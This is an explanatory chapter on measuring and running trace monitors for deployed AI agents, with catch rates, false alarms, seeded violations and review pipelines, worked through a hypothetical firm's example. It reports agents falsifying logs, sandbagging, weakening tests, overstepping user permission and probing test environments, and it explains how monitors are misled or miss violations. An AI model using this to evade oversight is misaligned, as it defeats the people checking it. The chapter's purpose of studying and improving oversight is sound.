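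The firm must also decide whether a failed attempt counts as a violation. The catch rates in METR's side-task experiment covered only successful attempts, but METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent runs for testing monitors, also counts failed ones. Counting failed attempts makes sense for a firm that wants early warning, since an agent may try something well before it can do it.

### Choosing the runs

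The harmless runs should be a random sample of ordinary work, including long and tedious jobs. They should also use the firm's normal reasoning setting, because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

Violations are harder to obtain. The simplest way is to instruct the agent to commit them in a copy of the firm's systems, but the agent may then write that it was told to, which makes the violations too easy for the monitor to detect. METR had a second model remove such remarks from the traces. It put the harmless traces through the same procedure so that the monitor could not identify the bad runs by signs of editing.

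Another way is to set up tasks that tempt the model to misbehave. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research describes a test in which GPT-5 could falsify a log. The model acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs when the prompt stated its goal mildly and in 21% when the prompt stated it strongly. A team could use strong wording to collect violations that nobody explicitly requested. But the frequency of misbehaviour in these runs depends on the prompt, so it can't serve as a base rate for ordinary work.

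The set also needs permitted runs that resemble violations. For example, a developer might ask the agent to correct a test whose expected value is wrong, or a manager might tell it to send the customer list to the company that mails the firm's catalogues. Without such runs, a monitor that flagged every edit in the test folder would score very well.

A monitor can misjudge what the user has permitted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Pairs of runs that differ only in what the user permitted would test for this error directly.

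The firm should report results on its look-alikes separately from those on the random sample. If the monitor flags 9 of 50 look-alikes, that is a warning about permissions, but adding those 50 runs to the random sample would overstate the false-alarm rate on everyday work.

### Labelling without the trace

The people who label the runs should work from outcomes, such as the final state of the files and the records on the mail server, and should not see the trace. If they look for violations by reading traces, they will label a run harmless when its trace doesn't mention the violation. The monitor will miss those runs too, and the team won't count them as misses.

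The way a team searches for real cases can have a similar effect. To find natural examples of cheating, METR used unusual scores, automatic classification and searches for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and then had people review each example. A word search is more likely to find cases in which the agent wrote about what it was doing.

Outcomes alone cannot identify some misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work, which can look the same as an honest failure. The firm can still label staged runs of this kind because it knows what it told the agent to do, but it should check that the agent obeyed. If six of sixty agents ignored the instruction to do poor work and the monitor correctly passed all six, counting them as misses would lower the measured catch rate from 89% (48 of 54) to 80% (48 of 60).

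### Fixing the threshold

A monitor model often returns a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which a run is flagged. These scores have no fixed meaning. For one combination of agent and monitor, METR had to set the threshold at 0.12 to flag 5% of innocent runs, even though the score was supposed to be a probability. A team that defaulted to 0.5 would have flagged far fewer runs, whether innocent or not.

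The firm should therefore divide its runs into two sets, choose the threshold on one and measure both error rates on the other. Measuring on the set used for tuning makes a monitor look more accurate than it is, as METR found with its clue detector. All runs of the same task should go in the same set, since otherwise the threshold may fit quirks of tasks that also appear in the measurement set. The exact threshold may not matter much. In MALT, the monitors rated most runs at either end of a 0-to-10 scale, so small changes in the threshold made little difference.

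### Planting a cue in a tool result

The error rates measure how often a verdict is right, but not whether a trace gives the agent's real reasons. The firm can test that by adapting the hint tests to its own agent.

Suppose the agent is choosing a paper supplier again, and its search tool returns the price lists. In half of the runs, the firm adds the line "The finance director likes Harlow Paper" to one result and changes nothing else. Harlow is expensive, so the agent chooses it in only 2 of 100 runs without the line, but in 62 of 100 with it. At least 60 of those 62 choices must be due to the line, so the firm can treat nearly all of the 62 traces as cases in which the line changed the outcome.

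People then read the 62 traces and found the remark in 24 of them (39%). In nine of those 24, the agent writes that it will ignore the remark and decide on price, so only 15 traces (24%) report that the remark affected the choice. The firm should publish both counts, because a trace can mention a cue and still misstate its influence.

Most published tests put the cue in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares identical cues in user messages and tool results, and also varies how explicit the cues are. Some models acknowledged an implicit cue from the user more often than an explicit one in a tool result, while others did the opposite. A published score for one placement is therefore a poor substitute for a team's own test of the other.

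Even if the agent writes in its trace that it used the remark, this does not prove that the written sentence affected its choice, because the agent may have chosen Harlow before it wrote anything. To find out, the firm would have to edit the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with three open models that normally included an expected item in over 99% of their answers. After the researchers inserted a hint against the item into the reasoning, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% of cases with an extreme hint and 44% with a plausible one. The text can clearly affect the answer, although inserted text may have more influence than text the model would have written itself. Teams can run this experiment only on models whose reasoning they can edit.

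### Taking the written reasoning away

A second local test asks whether an agent needs to write out its reasoning to misbehave. The firm instructs the agent to commit a violation in a copy of its systems, first with normal reasoning and then with reasoning switched off or cut to a few words. These invented results are from 50 runs of each kind:

| Task the firm set | Success with reasoning | Success without |
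|---|---|---|
| Email the customer list to an outsider | 98% | 96% |
| Change an expected value in a test | 94% | 90% |
| Hide a £40,000 shortfall from the auditor | 60% | 2% |

The agent hardly needs written reasoning for the first two acts, so a clean trace is not reassuring about either unless the monitor has a high measured catch rate for it. Hiding the shortfall does seem to need written reasoning. But one success in 50 trials without it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so the firm should run more trials before treating the act as impossible without reasoning.

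The test has to use the violation itself, because failure on an honest audit of the same accounts without reasoning would show only that the audit is hard. The firm must also check that the agent has not written its reasoning elsewhere, such as in code comments or notes in a file. If it has, success without a chain of thought means only that the monitor needs to read those files too.

A model may also fail simply because it has always reasoned before acting and suddenly can't. It might do much better with some practice, so the result applies only to the model as currently trained.

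There is also a limit to what success or failure can reveal about the agent's decisions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained probes on models' internal activity to detect a decision to use a tool before the visible reasoning began. Changing that signal changed the reasoning that followed. An agent might therefore need to write a long plan to hide the shortfall, yet have decided to hide it before writing the first word. A monitor would still have plenty to detect in the plan, but the reasons at the top might only explain a decision the agent had already made.

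### From mentions to a catch rate

Faithfulness and the catch rate are related, and the firm can calculate how. Let m be the share of bad runs whose trace mentions the act. Let d be the share of those runs that the monitor flags, and e the share it flags among bad runs with no mention. Then

catch rate = m × d + (1 − m) × e

If the violation appears in the trace in 60% of bad runs, and the monitor flags 90% of those runs and 10% of the other bad runs, it catches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58%, of all bad runs.

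The same figures show what goes wrong when people use the trace to label runs. If they recognise only the violations that the agent mentions, they leave all the others out of the count, and the firm measures a catch rate of 90%.

By separating the parts, the firm can also see where an improvement would help. A perfect reader of traces would raise d to 100%, but the catch rate would rise only to 64%. If the firm instead gave the monitor the record of actions, and it then flagged 60% of the silent violations, the catch rate would be 78%. If a new model mentioned its violations only half as often, m would fall to 30% and the original monitor would catch 34% of violations, even though it read each trace as well as before.

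A monitor can flag a run even if the trace never mentions what happened, because it may work that out from the rest of the text. In a harmless example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing a long multiplication never writes that 2 × 2 = 4, but any reader who knows this can still follow the trace.

This helps to explain a result from METR. Hiding the traces in MALT made little difference to how well monitors detected cheating, but it made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. Cheating usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, so e is high. An agent that underperforms on purpose may leave no evidence except the intention it wrote in its trace. METR had only a few cheating runs with visible traces, though, so the evidence for the cheating result is weak.

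The firm should take m from its seeded violations rather than the cue test, because an agent that fails to mention that a director's preference swayed it may still write "I'll email the list now". The cue test is a better guide to how far the firm can believe the agent's explanations.

### What sixty violations can establish

Suppose the firm has done all this, and on the runs it kept for measurement, its monitor catches 48 of 60 violations and flags 20 of 1,000 harmless runs. The catch rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 2%, but other samples of the same size would have given somewhat different rates. The 95% intervals, which express this uncertainty, are 68% to 88% for the catch rate and 1.3% to 3.1% for the false-alarm rate. If the firm repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

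A clean verdict therefore divides the odds that a run is bad by about 5 (0.98 / 0.20), though the plausible range is roughly 3 to 8. A flag multiplies the odds by 40 on the point estimates, and by about 22 to 68 if both rates are at the ends of their intervals. The firm would need around 250 violations to know the catch rate to within five percentage points.

These intervals assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. If the 60 violations came from only six tasks, and outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent runs, and the interval for the catch rate would widen to 56–93%. Runs from the same user can also be correlated. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks that Transluce found came from one person's sessions, possibly because that user's instructions contained unusually explicit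 rules about review. Adding tasks and users is usually more useful than collecting more runs from the ones a team already has.

The overall rate can also conceal a large difference between tasks. Suppose the 60 violations are 30 edits to tests and 30 leaks of customer data:

| Violation | Caught | Catch rate (95% interval) | A clean verdict divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a test | 29 of 30 | 97% (83–99%) | 29 |
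| Leaking customer data | 19 of 30 | 63% (46–78%) | 2.7 |
| Both | 48 of 60 | 80% (68–88%) | 4.9 |

The 80% is an average across both kinds of violation and doesn't describe either one. It would have been different if the firm had not staged equal numbers of each. The estimate of 29 is also uncertain because it rests on a single miss. If the catch rate were at the bottom of its interval, a clean verdict would divide the odds of a test edit by only about 6.

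### When the monitor misses nothing

A monitor that catches all 60 violations may still miss others. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would catch all 60 about one time in twenty, so the firm can rule out miss rates above roughly 5% but not smaller ones. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of violations tested. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 violations without a miss.

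Reports of perfect detection mean little without the number of cases. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI says its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction employees separately reported. If employees reported 10 interactions, the monitor could still be missing up to about a quarter of such cases, compared with up to about 3% if they reported 100.

### Estimating how often the agent misbehaves

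The firm now runs the monitor on live work and it flags 3% of runs. That is not the rate of misbehaviour, because some flags are false and some bad runs go unflagged. If p is the true rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of runs flagged, q, is

q = c × p + f × (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the firm it gives (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.013, or 1.3%. If the monitor had more missed bad runs than false alarms, the correction would increase the estimate instead.

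The 1.3% estimate of the misbehaviour rate is very uncertain, mainly because the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. At 3.1%, false alarms alone could account for every flag, while at 1.3%, the misbehaviour rate would be about 2.2%. Varying the catch rate over its whole interval moves the estimate only between 1.2% and 1.5%. A firm that wants to know how often its agent misbehaves should therefore check more harmless runs before it stages more violations. If it found 200 false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs, the remaining uncertainty about the false-alarm rate would put the estimate between 0.9% and 1.6%.

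Researchers have recently applied this correction to language models that act as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval to it that reflects uncertainty in both the test data and the human-labelled calibration data. The method also helps a team decide where to focus its labelling to narrow the interval. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, derives the same formula for records that a model has sorted into categories.

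The correction fails if the error rates come from runs unlike the live ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the judge's results on all the data and adjusts them by its average error on a small set that people have labelled. If people labelled a random sample of live runs, the firm could use this method without assuming that staged violations resemble real ones. Misbehaviour is rare, however, so a sample of 500 live runs would contain only six or seven bad ones at a rate of 1.3%.

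Reviewing only the flagged runs takes less work. In 10,000 live runs, the monitor would flag 300. If people reviewed all 300 and confirmed that 103 were bad, then 1.03% of all runs would be both bad and flagged. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives 1.3% bad runs again, and this estimate doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate. It still depends on a catch rate from staged runs, which reviewing only flagged runs can't correct.

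The same caution applies to published rates of misbehaviour. Transluce reports severe weakening of checks in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection of coding work. To avoid false positives in severe cases, the researchers had a second model argue that the behaviour was absent before it ruled on each one. That was sensible, since a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about half of those cases by itself.

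### Mistakes in the labels

People make labelling mistakes too, and when misbehaviour is rare, a few mistakes can badly distort a monitor's measured error rates. METR includes 8,229 runs in MALT that it presumed to be harmless but did not check by hand, and estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If 6% of the firm's harmless set were also mislabelled, its monitor would flag 80% of those hidden violations and 2% of the other runs, so the firm would measure a false-alarm rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. It might then raise the threshold to remove alarms that were correct. METR avoided this by testing monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

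Rechecking every flagged "harmless" run would reveal many such errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a similar check on a fact-checking model. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers had. OpenAI would have underrated the model if it had treated the human labels as the truth.

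But reviewing only disagreements favours the monitor, because nobody re-examines the runs that the person and the monitor both got wrong. The firm should also review some runs on which they agreed, and the reviewer should not know which verdict was the monitor's.

### Staged violations and natural ones

A catch rate from staged runs can be too high, as the section on measured error rates explained. For example, Anthropic reports that its monitor for Claude Code missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The monitor is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls.

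The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even 9% is worse than the staged result. The two sets also contain different kinds of misbehaviour, which may explain why the real cases were harder to catch. An eager agent that deletes too much is easier to mistake for one doing its job than an agent that posts passwords to a strange website.

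An outside test of the same product produced a far worse figure. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* recounts how researchers built 128 scenarios from four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting a service, and varied how clearly the user stated the request. The system allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%, partly because Claude Code approves some actions without consulting the monitor. Of the actions that should have been stopped and did reach the monitor, it missed 70%. A model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and reasonable people may disagree about what a deliberately vague request authorised. The stationery firm could not use either figure to predict results on its own invoices and customer lists.

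Natural cases are still the best check on staged ones, even in small numbers. If the firm has eight real incidents and its monitor caught five, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 31% to 86%, too wide to rule out 80%. But someone can read the three misses and stage more violations like them. METR also learned from its monitors' misses. Its best monitors caught 87% of cheating runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, yet monitors had failed to flag a few obvious cases that METR found by other methods. In one, the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its program, and the monitor gave the run the lowest possible suspicion score.

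There may be no natural examples of the worst behaviour. METR had 103 natural examples of cheating but none of serious sandbagging, and it advises against relying on transcript monitoring to catch such sandbagging. The firm should report which behaviours it has no natural examples of, next to the rates it has measured.

### A deception monitor with published error rates

Few developers publish the error rates of a trace monitor they use on real conversations, but OpenAI did in its 2025 GPT-5 system card. The monitor checked the chains of thought behind a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic for deception, which OpenAI defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking.

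OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones and that 81% of its flags were correct. OpenAI does not say how many conversations the set contained or who labelled them, so outsiders can't calculate confidence intervals for these figures or be sure that people did the labelling.

The precision is also hard to apply to live traffic because it depends on how common deception was in the test set. If half of the test set was deceptive, a precision of 81% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The false-alarm rate on live traffic must be much lower, since the monitor flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5 Thinking's responses. If 81% of the live flags were also correct, the corrected rate of deception would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. Without that assumption, and with a catch rate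 of 84%, the rate of deception could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations would have removed most of this uncertainty.

The 84% may also be closer to d than to the full catch rate. Under OpenAI's definition, a response can be deceptive simply by differing from the model's reasoning, so a labeller may need the trace to recognise deception. If so, the test set probably omits deception that left no sign in the trace. The comparison between the two models is more useful. GPT-5 Thinking drew fewer than half as many flags as o3 and was also less deceptive in separate tests where OpenAI disabled the model's tools or removed an image it needed.

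### When to measure again

The firm should repeat the full measurement after a change of base model or any of the other changes described in the previous section. Some changes are unannounced, so it also needs a routine check. It can track the share of live runs that the monitor flags and the average length of the traces, neither of which requires labels. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the error rates have changed, since the agent may be doing different work.

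The firm could also repeat its 60 seeded violations every month, but this would reveal only large changes. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, the difference between two monthly tests would be statistically significant about two times in three. A fall from 80% to 70% would be detected only about one time in four. Pooling several months' results would help detect slow declines.

The firm should write some new violations for each repeat test, because its staff will have adjusted the monitor's instructions after reading earlier misses, and the old runs will gradually become part of the tuning set. If the monitor misses a real violation, the firm should run a new test immediately, whatever the monthly figures show. It can also add the incident to its natural cases and check whether the act appears in the trace. If it does, the monitor needs better instructions or a better model; otherwise,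 the firm needs to give the monitor other evidence.

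## Running trace monitors on deployed agents

Once the stationery firm knows how often its monitor is wrong, it must decide when to run it, what to show it and who will handle its alerts. These choices affect the error rates as well as the cost. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which monitor the coding agents their own staff use. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary of research on AI governance, only these two companies appear to have published information about such monitoring.

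### Checking before an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can check each tool call before the software carries it out, or it can review the run later. Checking each call first can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. If each check takes two seconds, a run of 300 tool calls takes ten minutes longer. A later review causes no delay and leaves time for a slower, more careful monitor, but the agent may already have done harm, such as leaking a customer list.

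The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks actions before they run. Anthropic limits the delay by skipping the monitor for most actions. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, since the user can review and undo those edits. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites. The stationery agent's change to the test file would go through without a check because the file is in the project folder.

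When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or stops if no user is present. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry once, so checking actions before they run is practical even though few of them are harmful.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly reviewed their internal coding agents' actions after the agents have taken them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the review arrives about 30 minutes later. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 180 more calls in that time. The article describes an analysis by researchers at the University of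 Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, who point out that staff may have merged the agent's code into the shared codebase before a risk score arrives.

Delayed review works best for harm that can be undone. Anthropic justifies delayed review partly on these grounds in an April 2026 update on the risks of its models. It argues that for many of the dangerous actions it considers, staff could reverse the consequences, or the damage would be small compared with the benefit of catching a misbehaving model. The stationery firm could restore an edited test half an hour later but could not recall an email, so it would do better to check outgoing messages and payments before they go out and review the rest later.

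Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. It moved some of its checks earlier after its models reached real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier detects one, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

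Checking actions one at a time can miss a plan spread over many of them. OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks could get round a restriction through steps that each looked acceptable. In response, it built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged every miss to be low in severity. The replay was a favourable test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures like these.

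### How much of the traffic the monitor reads

Anthropic's April update describes several layers of review for its internal agents. One monitor reads everything that agents running on the most common agent software write, including their reasoning. A second monitor also reads the prompts. It covers everything the first one flags, plus 25% of the exchanges in which those agents take a consequential action. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sample is only 0.2%.

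A 25% sample covers much more than a quarter of what the agents do, because each sampled exchange includes the earlier part of the run. If Anthropic samples exchanges independently, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.75⁷) of reading at least one exchange from a run with seven consequential actions. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is 1.4% for seven actions and 75% for 700. A harmful act at the end of a run is easier to miss, since few later exchanges include it.

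Sampling a small share of traffic saves a lot of computing, but it depends on the team knowing where the danger is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's later report, says that all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended its later review to most other internal use of frontier agents.

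### Agents that can talk a monitor round

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may detect a plan, but a bad justification may also mislead it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this by rewriting the agent's reasoning in 800 runs of web tasks, leaving its actions and their results unchanged. Judge models then assessed the runs. The rewritten reasoning raised their false positive rates, meaning how often they marked failed runs as successful, by up to 90%.

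Invented signs of progress in the reasoning misled the judges more than changes of style did. Giving the judges better instructions and more compute reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers changed only the reasoning, so the reasoning must have caused the difference in the judges' verdicts. But they wrote it to mislead, so the experiment shows how far judges can be swayed and does not measure how often real agents produce such reasoning.

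In auto mode, Anthropic shows the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own text because the agent might claim, for instance, that the user had already approved a deletion, and the monitor might believe it. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a file or web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the monitor sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

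Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the monitor's input. This made the monitor worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame the decision. Because Anthropic added both kinds of text together, the result does not show how much of the decline came from the agent's messages. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

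This agrees with AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations when it read the complete reasoning. METR found that traces did help monitors detect side tasks, but those monitors had a different job. They were looking for a task they hadn't been told about, and an agent working on one will often write about it. The auto-mode monitor has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and that isn't for the agent to decide. An overeager agent may also sincerely think it is helping, so its trace would contain a justification and no hint of wrongdoing.

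A team can use both kinds of evidence without letting the trace cancel an alarm. One monitor reviews the user's instructions and the agent's actions, another reviews the trace, and an alarm from either counts. If each monitor flags 2% of harmless runs, the pair will flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their flags overlap. Anthropic also treats the two approaches as complementary, because an agent that hides its reasoning may still break a rule, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its intention in the trace.

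An agent's explanation of its work can also sway the people who review it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that an agent submits its code with an account of what it did and why. According to Help Net Security, they think reviewers tend to accept the stated intention, which makes the review less independent. The analysis relies on public descriptions of company procedures, so it identifies a plausible weakness without measuring it. Reviewers could easily guard against this by reading the changed code and reaching a provisional verdict before they open the agent's explanation.

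### Two thousand alerts a day

If a company has 100,000 agent runs a day and its monitor flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will get about 2,000 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or the full working day of 42 people.

A second stage can reduce this by looking again at the flagged runs, usually with a slower model. Imagine that 100 of the runs are bad and the first stage flags 80 of them. The second stage keeps 5% of the false alerts and 90% of the true ones:

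| | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 80 | 1,998 | 346 | 80% |
| Both stages | 72 | 100 | 29 | 72% |

The company saves more than 300 hours a day but fails to follow up eight bad runs that the first stage had flagged. Of the remaining alerts, 42% are true, up from 4%. A clean verdict is somewhat weaker evidence that a run is safe, because it multiplies the odds that the run is bad by 0.28 instead of 0.20.

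Whether eight lost cases are acceptable depends on what they are. The company could learn about them by reading a random 100 of the 1,906 discarded alerts each day, which would take nearly 17 hours a day. It would find about 13 bad runs a month, enough to notice if the second stage got much worse.

The invented rates are close to those Anthropic measured for auto mode. Its first stage gives an immediate yes or no, and it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. The second stage reasons only about the flagged actions, and it changed those rates to the final 0.4% and 17% given earlier. It therefore kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the correct flags. The 89% figure is rough because it reflects only five or six extra misses among 52 actions.

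In the outside test of auto mode with deliberately vague requests, false alarms were as much of a problem as misses. By BestHub's counts, the system blocked 20% of the actions it should have allowed (22 of 111) and only 19% of those it should have stopped. A block in those scenarios was therefore no evidence that an action was wrong, and it would still be weak evidence after generous corrections to the disputed labels.

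### What reaches a human reviewer

Anthropic discards far more flags than this when it reviews its own agents. It reported in February 2026 that its monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 complete transcripts. By April, Anthropic was reading about 50 runs a week, and the second stage of its main monitor removed 95% of the flags.

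The February tests covered the monitor but not the filter. In April Anthropic tested this second stage by planting five transcripts of staged misbehaviour in a day's traffic, and four reached a researcher. With so few cases, the true share of misbehaviour that reaches a researcher could be from about 38% to 96%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how this affects the catch rate.

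Real incidents can also be lost at this point. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher through the review system, probably because the second stage looked mainly for more dangerous kinds of behaviour. A filter that checks only for the harms its designers listed will discard the others. Anthropic reported a partial remedy for an earlier system, which monitored agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. It told the summarising model to watch for harms beyond the listed kinds, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

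GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge these systems from the published figures, because a high flag rate at the first stage is weak evidence of how much reaches a person. If a monitor reads 87% of bad runs, flags 93% of those, and passes on 80% of the flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the bad runs they see, the company will act on about 58% of all bad runs, the product of the four rates. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of traffic they monitor, the share of staged attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection.

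Reviewers are the least tested stage, and one study gives reason to doubt them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

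The testers added almost nothing to the monitor, stopping only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the two would have caught 943. Anthropic published the study when it made auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, and people might be more careful with their own files. But Anthropic also found that its users approve 97% of such requests in real work, so they probably don't read each one closely.

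A researcher who reads 50 flagged runs a week has more time and knows that something in each run looked suspicious, but can still make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms about flawed training environments as false, so the flaws stayed in training for longer. Long periods without a real problem may make such mistakes more likely, and Help Net Security notes that companies tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A company could check its reviewers by occasionally adding a staged violation to their queue.

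### The cost of reading long traces

The cost of a monitor depends mainly on how often it rereads the same text. Take a run of 100 tool calls in which each step, with its reasoning, adds 2,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the finished run once processes 200,000 tokens. One that reads the run so far before every call processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

or about 50 times as many. At an invented price of £1 per million tokens, a company with 100,000 such runs a day would pay £20,000 a day for a single reading of each run and about £1 million for the repeated readings.

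There are several ways to reduce this cost. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and if the discount were 90%, the repeated readings would cost about £119,000. Checking after every tenth call would cost £110,000 without any discount, but up to nine actions would go ahead unchecked. A short first stage also saves money, because in auto mode Anthropic pays for careful reasoning only on flagged actions. The second stage reads almost the same input as the first, so Anthropic gets most of that input at the reduced price.

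Reading a long run once takes little compute, but the monitor may overlook a brief violation. In Anthropic's test on 20 difficult transcripts, a monitor that answered immediately caught 90% of them. The rate fell to 68% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the transcript, and to 5% when it added another 200,000 after it. For a monitor that reasoned before answering, the rate fell from 87% to 63% and then to 32%. Anthropic's usual setup is less prone to this problem because it runs the monitor many times during a run. The stationery firm should measure its catch rate on runs as long as its real ones, because a rate measured on shorter runs may not hold for them.

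*Monitoring Monitorability* examines replacing an agent with a smaller one that reasons for longer. This raises the cost of monitoring as well as the cost of running the agent, because the monitor has more to read.

### Choosing the monitor model

A monitor that reasons before giving its verdict is slower and uses more tokens, but it can catch much more. In Anthropic's tests on 69 runs in which the agent had completed a hidden side task, switching to such a monitor raised the catch rate from 70% to 93%. It also raised the share of ordinary internal traffic flagged from 0.3% to 1%. If nearly all that traffic is harmless, a flag now multiplies the odds of a hidden side task by 93 instead of about 230, and a clean verdict multiplies them by 0.07 instead of 0.30. The change suits a company that wants to rely on clean verdicts and has a second stage to deal with the extra flags.

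Developers usually pick one of their strongest models as the monitor, so it often belongs to the same model family as the agent. Such a monitor is familiar with the agent's way of writing, but it may share the agent's blind spots or, in the worst case, cover up for it. To look for signs of this, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and tests. They chose a substantial minority of these without using the monitor's scores, for instance at random or by keyword search. They found few important problems that the monitor had missed and nothing that looked like deliberate tampering.

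Anthropic also gave Claude models staged opportunities to overlook another copy's misbehaviour and saw nothing worrying. That evidence is weaker because the tests were small, probably not very realistic, and graded largely by another Claude model. A monitor from a different developer would be a better safeguard against shared blind spots, but only if the agent's provider lets another company's model read the reasoning.

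A monitor can also be out of date on the day a new agent is deployed. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that a monitor will keep judging a new model by rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. A company could avoid this gap by running the seeded violations on the new agent before staff get access to it, and by using advance checks on more of its actions until the results are in.

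### Who can read the raw reasoning

A company that builds its own models can show its monitor the complete trace, but its customers often can't show theirs the same. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has returned summarised reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. The purpose is to prevent distillation, in which somebody trains a rival model on Claude's outputs.

Anthropic goes further with Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 that has more safeguards, by having a smaller model paraphrase the visible passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Fable writes between tool calls. A customer's monitor therefore receives a second model's version of the reasoning and of many of the remarks around it. Anthropic has a good reason to protect its models from copying, but the paraphrasing also leaves the monitor with less information.

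OpenAI also shows customers summaries of the reasoning. Its API can return the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue its work, but no outside monitor can read it. Users of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 can read and store the full reasoning. A firm that depends heavily on trace monitoring therefore has a reason to consider an open model, provided it can do the work.

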